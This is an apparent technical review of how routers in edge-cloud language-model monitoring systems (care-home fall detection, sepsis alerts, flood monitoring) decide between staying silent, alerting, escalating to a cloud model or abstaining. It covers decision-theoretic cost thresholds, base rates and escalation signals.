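# Abstention and escalation in language-model monitoring systems: balancing missed events, delay and alerts

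## What an edge router decides, and where an event can be missed

An automated monitoring system can abstain or escalate when it cannot settle a case with little computation. If it abstains, it gives no verdict and hands the case on, usually to a person. If it escalates, it sends the case to a larger, slower model for a second verdict. Both options matter most when the event is rare and dangerous, such as a fall, a flooded underpass or a patient developing sepsis. In these systems, a small language model (the edge model) runs near the sensors, a larger one (the cloud model) runs in a data centre, and software called the router decides what happens to each input. "Language model" has become a loose name here, since most of these models take images or sound along with text and answer a question about them.

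Selective prediction and cascades both predate language models. Selective prediction is the study of systems that answer some cases and abstain on the rest. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to Chow's rule for when a classifier should reject a case. Cascades run a low-compute model first and a higher-compute one only when the first has low confidence. They descend from earlier work on detection.

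Parts of the design are already in use. *MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a person detector and a small vision-language model that ran over ten cameras in an underground mine for four months. People checked every finding and confirmed 89 safety violations, compared with 32 from the site's routine inspections, which covered 18 hours of the day. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis monitor in two San Diego emergency departments that alerts immediately on a high risk score and consults a language model only when the score falls in an uncertain middle band. The share of its alerts that were right rose from 25% to 58%, and it still caught 71% of septic patients. Two more systems are on trial. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026)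 reports a test of a thermal-camera fall screener in one occupied room, and *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a street-flood monitor of which only the edge half was run. The path below is a composite, and none of the four systems has every stage of it.

### One clip, from sensor to person

A care home might have a thermal camera and a microphone in every bedroom. These sensors produce a continuous stream of frames and sound, nearly all of it uneventful and far too much to run through a language model.

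The wake gate is a lightweight detector that monitors the whole stream continuously and passes on a short clip around each moment when something changes, such as a thud together with movement. No model receives the rest. The room in Junca and Junca's trial produced 395 clips in 76 hours of ordinary life, or about 125 a day, so a home with about 64 such rooms would produce 8,000 a day.

The edge model runs on a server in the building. It receives one clip and a fixed question, and returns a verdict ("event" or "no event") with a measure of confidence. For private homes, Zhou (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services*, sets out the principle of processing locally by default and falling back on the cloud only with the user's authorisation and an auditable record.

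The router receives the verdict and the confidence. It may also use the state of the network or the number of cases already waiting. It has no access to the correct answer, so its decisions can only be as good as these signals.

If the router sends the case onward, the cloud model receives either the clip itself or a condensed version. *CoSense-LLM* (Akgul, Eplik and colleagues, 2025) transmits only short codes and redacted metadata, and the raw sensor data never leaves the device. This protects residents' privacy, but it also limits which errors the cloud model can correct, because it cannot recover information the on-device encoder discarded.

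The path ends with an alert, a message that requires a person to act now. BCP Council's *acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026) describes a six-home pilot in which sound and motion sensors alert staff through a handheld device. Staff then have to walk to the room, which takes longer than a system diagram may suggest. One English scheme put 800 fall-detecting ceiling lights into 80 care homes, according to NHS Lancashire and South Cumbria ICB's *AI ceiling light reduces falls* (2026). The evaluation in Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third* found that staff took an average of 11 minutes to respond to a fall before the lights were installed and 2.99 minutes afterwards. Neither project is described as using a language model, but this last stage would be much the same with one.

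### The router's four choices

For each clip the router does one of these things:

- It accepts "no event". The clip goes into storage and nobody looks at it.
- It alerts, and a carer's handset rings.
- It escalates, and the clip goes to the cloud model.
- It abstains, and the clip joins a named next step, such as a review queue.

Other writers use these terms differently. Chatrath and colleagues use "escalation" to mean sending a finished result to a human reviewer. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) proposes a test for hospital software that lists answering, abstaining and escalating as separate actions, and scores escalation as a decision that can be right or wrong rather than as a sign of general caution. In what follows, escalation always means escalation to the cloud model.

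Accepting and alerting both end the software's handling of a case. Escalating postpones the decision until the router has a second verdict, and then it chooses again. Abstaining leaves the case undecided, and until somebody opens it, a resident on the floor is as badly off as if the system had answered "no event". For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues object to reporting an abstention rate alone, which "says nothing about what happens to deferred cases", and they include the human review path in what they measure.

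A little arithmetic shows how soon the next step can fill up. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) treats the reviewers as a queue. If inputs arrive at a rate λ, the system abstains on a share r of them, and each of k reviewers clears μ cases in the same unit of time, the backlog stays bounded only while

λ · r < k · μ.

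If the care home has one reviewer on duty round the clock who needs two minutes per clip, that reviewer can check 720 clips a day, or 9% of the 8,000. If the router abstains on more than 9% of clips, the queue grows without limit, and because clips arrive in bunches, waits become long well below that rate. The delay also slows learning. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a system improves its policy using experts' answers, but the answer to a deferred case arrives only when the expert reaches it in the queue. If instead nobody reads the queue between midnight and seven, an abstention at two in the morning causes a five-hour delay.

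Abstention in monitoring differs from abstention in chatbots. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query", including refusals of harmful requests. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests it on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. With a chatbot, "I don't know" can be a complete and correct reply, because the user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. The resident in the care home asked nothing and will not see the reply, so they cannot respond to it in either way. The reasons for abstaining also differ, because "did somebody fall in this room?" always has an answer, even when the clip does not contain it. A good score on unanswerable questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will hand over the right clips.

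In the care home, an edge model may return "cannot tell, the bed blocks the view", and that may be the correct description of the clip. This output becomes an abstention only when the router sends the clip to someone. Chatrath and colleagues make a similar distinction in their clinical example, where an agent can give "indeterminate" as its verdict on a patient's record, and whether a clinician should check that verdict is a separate decision.

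### Where an event gets lost

When a resident falls, the system can miss the event before any clip exists, because a camera has lost power or a cable has come loose. Zhou and colleagues warn that such faults are especially dangerous when they happen silently, since staff in the office may not be able to tell a dead sensor from a quiet night.

Even when the sensor works, an event may never trigger the gate, because every gate is built on assumptions about what an event looks like. The gate in the thermal prototype responds to sharp sounds and sudden movement, so a quiet, slow collapse in a busy room does not trigger it. A person detector, such as the one in the mine, discards every frame in which it detects nobody, including frames that show a worker it failed to recognise.

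The edge model may be confident and wrong. Routers are least able to catch this error because they send clips to the cloud model when the edge model is unsure. The clip is stored as "no event" and nobody reviews it, so the missed event goes unnoticed.

The cloud model may also be wrong about an escalated clip. It helps to the extent that it fails on different clips from the edge model. If the camera caught only the foot of the bed, neither model has the evidence it needs. When the cloud model overrules the edge model, it can also cause a missed event by changing a correct but uncertain "event" to a confident "no event".

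A correct answer may arrive too late. The request has to cross a network and queue on third-party servers, and in the thermal prototype one home request in ten took longer than 74 seconds. How much delay is acceptable depends on the emergency. After a fall, a person may be on the floor for much longer than a minute, but when someone is choking, a minute is a large part of the time available to help.

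Finally, a carer may ignore the alert or have silenced the handset. An event is also missed if the system abstains on a clip and nobody opens it, but this will not appear in a count of silent misses because the system never classified the clip as containing no event.

How easily a missed event can be found afterwards depends on the stage at which it was missed. An ignored alert remains in a log with a timestamp. A confident miss leaves a stored clip with the wrong label, which somebody could find only by watching clips the system had dismissed. If the gate never triggered, there is no clip, and staff learn of the fall from the resident or from whoever finds them in the morning. A builder who counts only what the software recorded will therefore tend to blame the later stages and overrate the gate.

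### Sensitivity, specificity, precision and base rate

Suppose that two of the day's 8,000 clips show real emergencies. The base rate, the share of inputs that contain a real event, is then 0.025%, or one clip in 4,000. Suppose also that the edge model works alone and that every clip it labels an event raises an alert. Its sensitivity, the share of real events that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-events that it correctly leaves alone, is 99%. All these figures are illustrative. An average day then looks like this:

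| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| No emergency | 80 | 7,918 | 7,998 |
| All clips | 81.8 | 7,918.2 | 8,000 |

The model catches 1.8 of the 2 emergencies and raises about 80 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is 1.8 / 81.8, or about 2%. A carer who answers every alert will respond to one every 18 minutes, day and night, and will find nothing wrong 44 times for each real emergency.

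Nothing in the model's own figures looks alarming, and that is the difficulty. A false positive rate of 1% per clip sounds small. Staff experience the false alarm rate per day, which is the same 1% multiplied by 7,998 chances to be wrong. Precision depends on the base rate as much as on the model:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

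The same model has a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the clips show emergencies. Perfect sensitivity would raise its precision in the care home only from 2.2% to 2.4%. For half the alerts to be real, specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.98%.

A test set can differ greatly from live video, as the mine study shows. Of the 862 events in its test set, 732 were violations, a base rate of 85%. The model of Wu and colleagues reached a precision of 88% on this set, but it flagged 75 of the 130 clips without a violation, a specificity of 42%. If one clip in a hundred contained a violation, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 1%. That estimate is probably too low, because the 130 clips may well have been harder to classify than ordinary footage, but the 88% cannot carry over to live video. Precision also varied, though less, between hospital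 departments. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, an early version of the San Diego monitor had a specificity of 93.0% in intensive care and 93.5% in the emergency department, and ranked patients by risk about equally well in both. Its precision was 38% in intensive care and 20% in the emergency department, most likely because sepsis was rarer among the emergency patients.

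Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here. The edge model scores 99.0%, which is lower than the 99.975% that a device would score if it never raised an alert.

The 0.2 in the table deserves as much attention as the 80. It means that the system accepts a clip of an emergency as "no event" once every five days, or about 73 times a year. These misses are a tenth of all emergencies, but only about one in 40,000 accepted clips. Someone who checked a thousand accepted clips would almost certainly find no misses and could be wrongly reassured.

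Even the 90% overstates how well the system works, because it covers only the clips that reached the model. The measure that matters to the residents is event recall, the share of real events for which a person was alerted in time to act, and every stage reduces it. If the gate wakes for nine emergencies in ten, the edge model flags nine in ten of those, and nine in ten of the resulting alerts arrive in time, event recall is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. The table's two emergencies are only those for which the gate woke. If the gate misses one in ten, the home would have another emergency every four or five days that is not among the 8,000 clips.

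## Setting the costs and deriving the decision rule

A missed fall does far more harm than a needless walk to a bedroom. A router that weights the two errors equally will almost never act, because "no event" is nearly always the right answer. The builder can use decision theory to account for the difference, by assigning a cost to each outcome and estimating the probability of an event. The router then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Engineers first worked out this method for machines that read printed characters.

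### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned a weight to each kind of error, to rejecting a character and to reading it correctly, then derived the system with the lowest expected total. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. In the simplest case, an error has a cost of 1, a correct answer has a cost of 0 and a rejection has a cost of c. The expected cost of answering is then the probability of being wrong, so the machine should reject whenever that probability exceeds c. For a question with two answers, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule as two cut-offs on the probability of "yes". The machine answers "yes" above 1 − c, answers "no" below c, and rejects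 in between. If c is 0.2, it rejects when the probability of "yes" is between 20% and 80%.

That version would be dangerous in a care home. It treats a clip with a 5% chance of a fall as a confident "no event", because that answer is 95% likely to be right. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, extended Chow's rule to a full table of costs, in which the two kinds of error can have different costs and rejecting a real event can cost more than rejecting a non-event. Two separate thresholds then replace the single c, and they need not be equally far from 0 and 1.

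Some costs are hard to state in one unit, such as an injury from a missed fall and the few minutes of somebody's time that a rejection takes. Selective classification avoids this problem by replacing Chow's rejection cost with a limit. A selective classifier combines a model with a selection function that decides which inputs the model may answer. The builder can cap the average cost of errors on the answered inputs and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise that average cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both versions lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which is to answer only where the expected cost of answering is below a threshold. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a battery-limited sensor that can either answer by itself or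 query an accurate model in the cloud.

All of this looks only at the first model, although whoever receives the rejected case may get it wrong too. Learning to defer takes the second judge's errors into account. Madras and colleagues proposed it in 2018, according to Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. They trained the model and the deferral rule together and counted the human's mistakes in the training objective. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) replaced that objective with one that leads to the best rule, given enough data. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, carried the result over to cascades, with the larger model in the expert's place. The best rule there is to defer when

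P(larger model is right) − P(smaller model is right) > c,

where c is the cost of running the larger model, measured in errors.

### The cost of each action

The same method works for the care home's router, although it has four actions and very unequal costs. Let p be the probability that a clip shows a real event, given everything the router has received about it. The unit of cost is one false alert, in which a carer walks to a room, finds nothing wrong and walks back. "Silence" means the router accepts "no event".

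| | If there is an event | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1,000 | 0 |
| Alert | 0 | 1 |
| Escalate | 60.05 | 0.07 |
| Abstain | 300.2 | 0.2 |

These costs, like the edge model's figures, are illustrative. If a needless visit takes ten minutes, they make a missed event equivalent to 167 hours of a carer's time.

In the escalation row, sending a clip to the cloud costs 0.05. If the clip shows an event, the delay in getting help adds 10, and the cloud model's 5% chance of missing the event, at 1,000 per miss, adds another 50. If the clip shows no event, the model's 2% chance of raising a false alert adds 0.02. In the abstention row, two minutes of a reviewer's time costs 0.2, and the wait adds 300 if the clip shows an event. The abstention figures assume that the reviewer always reaches the right answer in the end.

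Weighting the two columns by p and 1 − p gives the expected cost of each action:

- silence: 1,000p
- alert: 1 − p
- escalate: 0.07 + 59.98p
- abstain: 0.2 + 300p

If we leave abstention aside for now, the router minimizes cost by staying silent when p is below about 0.0075% (one clip in 13,400), escalating when p is between 0.0075% and about 1.5%, and alerting at once when p is higher. Silence and escalation cost the same where 1,000p = 0.07 + 59.98p, which gives the lower threshold, p = 0.07 / 940.02. Escalating and alerting cost the same where 0.07 + 59.98p = 1 − p, which gives the upper threshold, p = 0.93 / 60.98.

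| Probability of an event | Silence | Escalate | Alert | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.00 | Silence |
| 0.025% (the average clip) | 0.25 | 0.085 | 1.00 | Escalate |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | Escalate |
| 1% | 10 | 0.67 | 0.99 | Escalate |
| 5% | 50 | 3.07 | 0.95 | Alert |

For other costs, let M be the cost of a missed event, D the cost of delay per event, E the fee for escalating, s the cloud model's sensitivity and f its false positive rate, with a false alert still costing 1. The two thresholds are then

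lower = (E + f) / (sM − D + f)

upper = (1 − f − E) / (1 − f + D + (1 − s)M).

Doctors have used the same algebra for decades. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives a physician three options, separated by two threshold probabilities: withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces part of the reasoning to Peirce, who in 1884 weighed the profit from a correct tornado forecast against the loss from a false one. Pauker and Kassirer's formulas match the two above except that they count the harm of testing for every patient, whereas the delay in the care home harms only residents who have had an emergency. Without that delay, the care home's upper threshold would be 1.8%.

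The derivation assumes that the router follows the cloud model's verdict. This is the right choice across the whole escalation band, though only narrowly at the top. After the verdict, the router can't escalate further, so it should alert if p exceeds about 0.1%, the point at which silence and alerting have the same expected cost. A clip escalated at p = 1.5% and labelled "no event" by the cloud model still has about a 0.08% probability of containing an event, so the router should stay silent.

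### What falls inside the band

The average clip has a 0.025% probability of containing an event, which already puts it in the escalation band. If the router knows only that the wake gate fired, it should send the clip to the cloud, since the expected cost is about a third of that of staying silent. The router may therefore accept "no event" only when the probability that nothing happened exceeds 99.9925%, but it may call a carer when the probability of an event is only 1.5%.

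A deferral rule based on accuracy gets this wrong because it would never escalate an average clip. The cloud model is right on about 98% of such clips, less often than a system that always answers "no event". Jitkrittum and colleagues note that their formulation extends easily to unequal costs, and this extension is essential for rare events.

The edge model must also report its confidence in each label. In the earlier example, 2.2% of the clips it labelled "event" were real events, which is above the upper threshold. About 0.0025% of the clips it labelled "no event" were real events, which is below the lower threshold. A router that received only these labels would alert on the first group, stay silent on the second and never escalate. The cloud model is useful only if the edge model's confidence separates the doubtful clips in each group from the rest.

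Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, found some support for sending everything to the cloud without a router, at least on difficult mathematics problems. When delay carried no price, a large model alone usually gave better value than a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. With delay priced at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $1,000. One cascade, however, did better than the large model alone at almost every error cost they tried, up to $10,000. Its first model, Llama 3.1 405B, was a poor solver but unusually good at judging whether its own answers were correct.

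In the care home, sending all 8,000 clips to the cloud would cost about 680 a day, against 280 for acting on the edge model's labels. Even if escalation were free, the two options would cost about the same, because the cloud model in this example raises twice as many false alerts as the edge model. If the cloud model's false positive rate were 0.1% and the fee negligible, sending everything would cost only about 130 a day. The case for a router therefore depends on both models' measured error rates, and a cheaper, more precise cloud model could remove the need for one.

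A better cloud model widens the band of probabilities in which escalation is best. With a perfect model, the band would run from 0.005% to 8.6%. If the cloud model caught only 80% of events, the upper threshold would fall from 1.5% to 0.44%, because the router should not wait for a model that often misses real emergencies. Raising the delay cost from 10 to 100 would lower the upper threshold from 1.5% to 0.62%. False alarms mainly affect the lower threshold, which a false positive rate of 10% would raise to 0.016%. Böttcher and Felder find the same pattern in medicine, where the range of probabilities that justifies a test shrinks as the test becomes more expensive or harmful.

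The 95% should be measured on the clips that the router would escalate. The calculation assumes that the cloud model's errors are independent of the edge model's. Böttcher and Felder make the same assumption for medical tests and say it may fail in practice. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) point out in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* that language models of different sizes tend to err on the same inputs. A cloud model that catches 95% of all events may therefore catch a much smaller share of those on which the edge model is uncertain, in which case the 80% case is more realistic.

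### Abstaining when the cloud is out of reach

With these costs, abstention is always worse than escalation while the cloud is reachable. Its cost is higher at p = 0 (0.2 against 0.07) and rises five times as fast with p.

During an outage, the router can only stay silent, alert or abstain. Silence and abstention have the same expected cost at p = 0.2 / 700, or about 0.029%, and abstention and alerting have the same expected cost at p = 0.8 / 301, or about 0.27%. The router should send a clip to the review queue when p is between those values. For the average clip, p is just below that range, so the router should accept the clip as "no event", although it would have escalated it without the outage. An outage therefore increases the number of silent misses even when the router follows the best available rule.

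The delay charge greatly narrows the range in which abstaining is best. If abstaining cost a flat 0.2 and waiting did no harm, as in the simpler versions of Chow's rule, abstaining would be best for event probabilities from 0.02% to 80%. Charging 300 for each event that waits lowers the upper limit to 0.27%. A builder who copies a rejection rule from document processing, where a rejected page can wait until morning, will send urgent clips to a queue.

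Abstention looks better when model calls are expensive and rejecting a case does little harm. Zellinger and colleagues gave the first model in a cascade two confidence thresholds. It answered when its confidence was high, deferred to the larger model when it was lower, and abstained without consulting the larger model when it was very low. Across six question-answering and summarisation benchmarks, this early abstention cut model costs by 13% and errors by 5%, while abstentions rose by 4.1%. Their combined measure of cost, error and abstention improved by only 2.2%, mostly where they had set a low penalty for abstaining. In the care home, by contrast, a review costs four times as much as an escalation, even before counting the cost of delay.

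Abstention can be better than escalation even with the network up. Suppose the bed hides most of the floor and the cloud model catches only half the events in such clips, while a reviewer can phone the night staff to ask. Escalating then costs 0.07 + 509.98p, and abstention is the better choice when p is between about 0.06% and 0.27%. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe the general problem that a rule based only on the first model's confidence will forward cases on which the second model does no better. The router would need some sign that the view is blocked, in addition to a low confidence score.

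The figures of 0.2 and 300 also hold only if the reviewer keeps up with the queue. Alves and colleagues argue that a fixed cost per deferral cannot ensure this, because the number of people on duty changes. Their method estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, then assigns cases to minimize the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's current capacity. In simulated fraud detection with nine synthetic analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

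They also object to training the first model and the deferral rule together, because the first model then learns to do badly on the cases it usually defers. An edge model trained this way would be weakest during an outage, when it has to judge those cases alone.

### Who sets the cost ratio

The figure of 1,000 largely determines both thresholds, and nobody measured it. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as the amount the organisation deploying the system would pay to avoid it. They illustrate this with medical diagnosis, starting from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000. They assume that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, that two thirds of lawsuits arise from a real error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. About one error in 1,500 then leads to a lawsuit, so the price of an error is about $333.

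The method is easy to copy, but it measures only what errors cost the hospital, so it leaves out harm to patients who never sue. This is a serious flaw for a monitoring system. Few families would ever connect a resident's night on the floor with a stored clip, so the organisation would assign the lowest cost to the errors that are hardest to discover.

In a care home, false alerts take up staff time and disturb residents' sleep, missed events injure residents, and the operator pays the escalation fees. Staff, residents and the operator therefore all have a claim to be consulted. Asking how many needless visits they would accept to find one more resident on the floor is likely to work better than asking for a ratio. The answer may differ between residents. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is no agreed way to determine the probability at which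 doctors should treat, and that this probability depends on how ill the patient is and how much weight clinicians and patients give to each risk. A resident with fragile bones could reasonably have a higher M than a neighbour who often sits on the floor to stretch.

Every alert threshold implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alert, even if nobody chose it. Without escalation, alerting is worthwhile when the probability of an event exceeds C₀ / (C₀ + C₁), where C₀ is the cost of a false alert and C₁ is the cost of a miss. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) gives this formula for cost-sensitive learning in general. A threshold of 50%, the default in much software, counts a missed fall as no worse than one false alert, while a threshold of 10% counts it as equal to nine false alerts.

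The ratio is uncertain, so the next table shows how much depends on it. The table raises and lowers the cost of a missed event tenfold and keeps the delay cost at a hundredth of it, because delay is part of the same harm.

| Missed event, in false alerts | Escalate above | Alert above | Action for the average clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.075% | 13% | Silence |
| 1,000 | 0.0075% | 1.5% | Escalate |
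| 10,000 | 0.00075% | 0.15% | Escalate |

Both thresholds move roughly tenfold, but the decision for the average clip changes only once, when a missed event counts as much as about 300 false alerts. People who disagree over whether a missed event is worth 1,000 or 10,000 false alerts can therefore still agree that the average clip should go to the cloud. They will disagree about a clip with a 1% chance of an event, which would go to the cloud at the first ratio and trigger an immediate alert at the second. Zellinger and Thomson recommend tables of this kind and found that the best choice of model often stayed the same over a wide range of prices.

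### Limits in place of costs

The cost rule does not limit the number of alerts. It assigns a cost of 1 to each false alert, whether it is the first of the night or the eightieth, and at the 1.5% threshold it will send a carer out even when 65 of 66 such visits would find nothing. A builder may prefer to set the number of alerts by what the home can tolerate. Chow's first paper offered a rule of this kind, which minimises errors for a given rejection rate.

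One way to limit misses is the Neyman-Pearson approach, which *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes as choosing, among classifiers whose miss rate stays below a set bound, the one with the fewest false alarms. The bound has to apply to the share of events missed, not the share of all verdicts that are wrong. If the home asked for at most one error per thousand accepted clips, a system that always answered "no event" would meet that limit at this base rate while missing every event.

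Escalation alone may also fail to meet a limit on misses. If the home will accept missing at most 2% of the events that reach the router, escalating every clip is not enough, because the cloud model misses 5%. The router would have to alert immediately on clips containing at least 60% of the events and escalate all the rest, however much the alerts disrupted the staff's night.

The other kind of limit applies to alerts, escalations or reviews. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a cap on the share of deferred cases has the same effect as some particular cost of deferring, so setting a limit implicitly sets a cost. Suppose that a cap on alerts forces the home to ring the handset only above 10%. With the same cloud model, and delay again at a hundredth of the cost of a miss, that threshold is optimal only if a missed event is as bad as about 140 false alerts. The managers should know that their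 cap implies this ratio. A nightly cap also changes the ratio without anyone deciding to, because on a night with several emergencies it suppresses alerts that would have gone through on a quiet night.

A cap on escalations is hard to apply when the edge model gives coarse scores. If a thousand clips share the threshold score and the cloud budget has room for only 400 of them, the scores can't determine which to send. The optimal rule of Franc and colleagues breaks such ties at random. A system designer may find that hard to defend after an accident, so finer scores are the better remedy.

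Chatrath and colleagues combine limits with costs by fixing a target for reliability and choosing the lowest-cost policy of human review that meets it. If no policy does, the procedure returns none, which is useful for a buyer to know before installation. Two systems in their clinical test were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. A home that chose the system with the higher accuracy would therefore have paid for more human review.

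### Estimating very small probabilities

All these thresholds assume that the router has the true value of p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes the standard objection that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The objection is stronger for rare events, because the lower threshold requires the router to tell a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.001%. To confirm with 95% confidence that the event rate in a group of clips is below 0.0075%, a builder would need a sample of about 40,000 clips with no events, which would take one reviewer eight weeks of round-the-clock work.

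Training data can also distort the scale. Because real events are scarce, developers often train on roughly equal numbers of events and non-events. An otherwise accurate model trained this way would give the average clip a score of 50%, and a router that treated that score as p would alert on it. On that model's scale, the escalation band runs from about 23% to 98%. Correcting the scores takes simple arithmetic but requires the home's base rate, which is uncertain when there are only two emergencies a day. Estimating probabilities and thresholds from held-out data requires a separate method.

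Ordinary operation provides little of the missing evidence. In the setting that Gangrade and colleagues study, the device learns the correct answer only when it queries the cloud, so it gets no feedback on the inputs it answers itself. They therefore send some inputs to the cloud at random, including ones the device could have answered. In the care home, where the edge model alone misses an event every five days, randomly checking 1% of the accepted clips would find one miss about every 500 days.

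An error in p matters little close to a threshold, where the two neighbouring actions cost nearly the same. Further away, an underestimate can cost much more than an overestimate. Escalating a clip that shows nothing wastes 0.07, however wrong the estimate was. Staying silent on a clip whose true probability is 1%, because the router estimated it at 0.001%, costs 10 when escalation would have cost 0.67. A builder who distrusts the estimates should therefore set the lower threshold below its calculated value, and can calculate the effect in advance. For every thousand extra clips without an event that go to the cloud, the home pays 50 in fees and gets 20 more false alerts.

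## Choosing the signal that triggers escalation

The router computes an escalation signal from the edge model's output, the clip or records of past cases. The signal is an estimate of the probability of an event, or a substitute for that probability. If it is no higher for missed falls than for uneventful nights, no threshold will separate the two.

Nearly all the evidence on these signals comes from question answering, where a model works through maths or multiple-choice problems and a router passes some of them on. This evidence is useful for comparing signals, but gives little indication of how any of them would perform when one clip in 4,000 shows an emergency.

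### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A builder who wants to escalate "the hard cases" could be asking whether the edge model is wrong, whether the cloud model would be right, or whether escalating would change the outcome for the better. The answers differ:

| Edge model | Cloud model | Is the edge model wrong? | Would the cloud model be right? | Would escalating help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
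| Right | Right | No | Yes | No |
| Right | Wrong | No | No | No, it does harm |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | No | No |

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) defines an escalation as wasted if the small model already had the right answer, and as harmful if the large model then replaced that answer with a wrong one. Every harmful escalation is therefore also wasted. Neither term covers cases that both models get wrong, although paying for the large model brings no benefit there either.

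They measured both rates on 250 school-level maths word problems from GSM8K, using Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. When the router escalated 17% of the problems, 9.3% of the escalations were wasted and 2.3% were harmful. When it escalated 89%, these figures rose to 30.0% and 8.5%.

A care home should not aim for a low wasted rate. Its escalation band ends at a 1.5% probability of an event, so even with a perfect router, at least 98.5% of escalated clips would show no event. If the edge model had labelled them "no event", nearly all those escalations would count as wasted but would still be worth making. Harmful escalations matter much more, especially those in which the cloud model misses a fall that the edge model had detected.

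The usual measure of a signal is its AUROC. For detecting errors, this is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC means little unless its author states which outcome the signal is predicting, because the same signal can score differently for different outcomes. On the GSM8K problems, disagreement among the small model's answers had an AUROC of 0.871 for whether the small model was wrong, 0.639 for whether the large model was wrong, and 0.734 for whether escalating would help.

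The signal carries information about the large model only because some problems are hard for both. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives what this overlap costs. For two models, the gain in accuracy over escalating at random, averaged over all escalation rates, is

a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½),

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and large models, and A₁ and A₂ are the signal's AUROCs for predicting whether each is right. On GSM8K the small model was right 37.2% of the time and the large one 48.4%, so the formula gives 0.087 − 0.035, or a gain of about 5 percentage points. Averaging the gains that Pishehvar and colleagues measured gives nearly the same figure. The overlap in difficulty therefore cost the router about two fifths of what the signal could have earned.

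Rare events make a pooled AUROC even less informative. Of the care home's about 80 wrong verdicts a day, only 0.2 on average are missed emergencies. A signal could rank every false alarm as less certain than all the correct verdicts, and every missed emergency as more certain than all of them, and still have an AUROC above 0.99 for predicting the edge model's errors. A builder should compute the AUROC separately for the clips labelled "no event", where every error is a missed emergency.

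The main candidates are these:

| Signal | What the router uses | Extra work per clip | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's probability for the word "event" | None | Confident errors |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes after its verdict | A few words of output | Confident errors and fine differences |
| Disagreement among samples | The spread of k repeated answers | k − 1 more runs | Errors the model repeats every time |
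| Unfamiliar input | The distance to the nearest known clips | One pass through an encoder | Errors on ordinary-looking clips |
| Fixed rules | Whether a listed condition holds | Almost none | Anything nobody listed |
| Learned benefit | A prediction of what the cloud model would add | A small extra model | Kinds of case absent from its training |

### The model's own probabilities

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the only allowed answers are "event" and "no event", the router can read their probabilities without extra computation. Researchers often reduce these to an uncertainty score, such as the gap between the top two probabilities or the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. With only two possible answers, all these scores rank clips in the same order, because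 each depends only on how far the probability is from 50%.

An uncertainty score is the wrong signal for the care home because it peaks when the probability of an emergency is 50%, and at that probability the router should call a carer at once. In the escalation band, from 0.0075% to 1.5%, entropy is only 0.001 to 0.11 bits, out of a maximum of 1. A router that escalated the most uncertain clips would therefore delay help for the likeliest emergencies and accept the first verdict on many of the clips that most needed a second.

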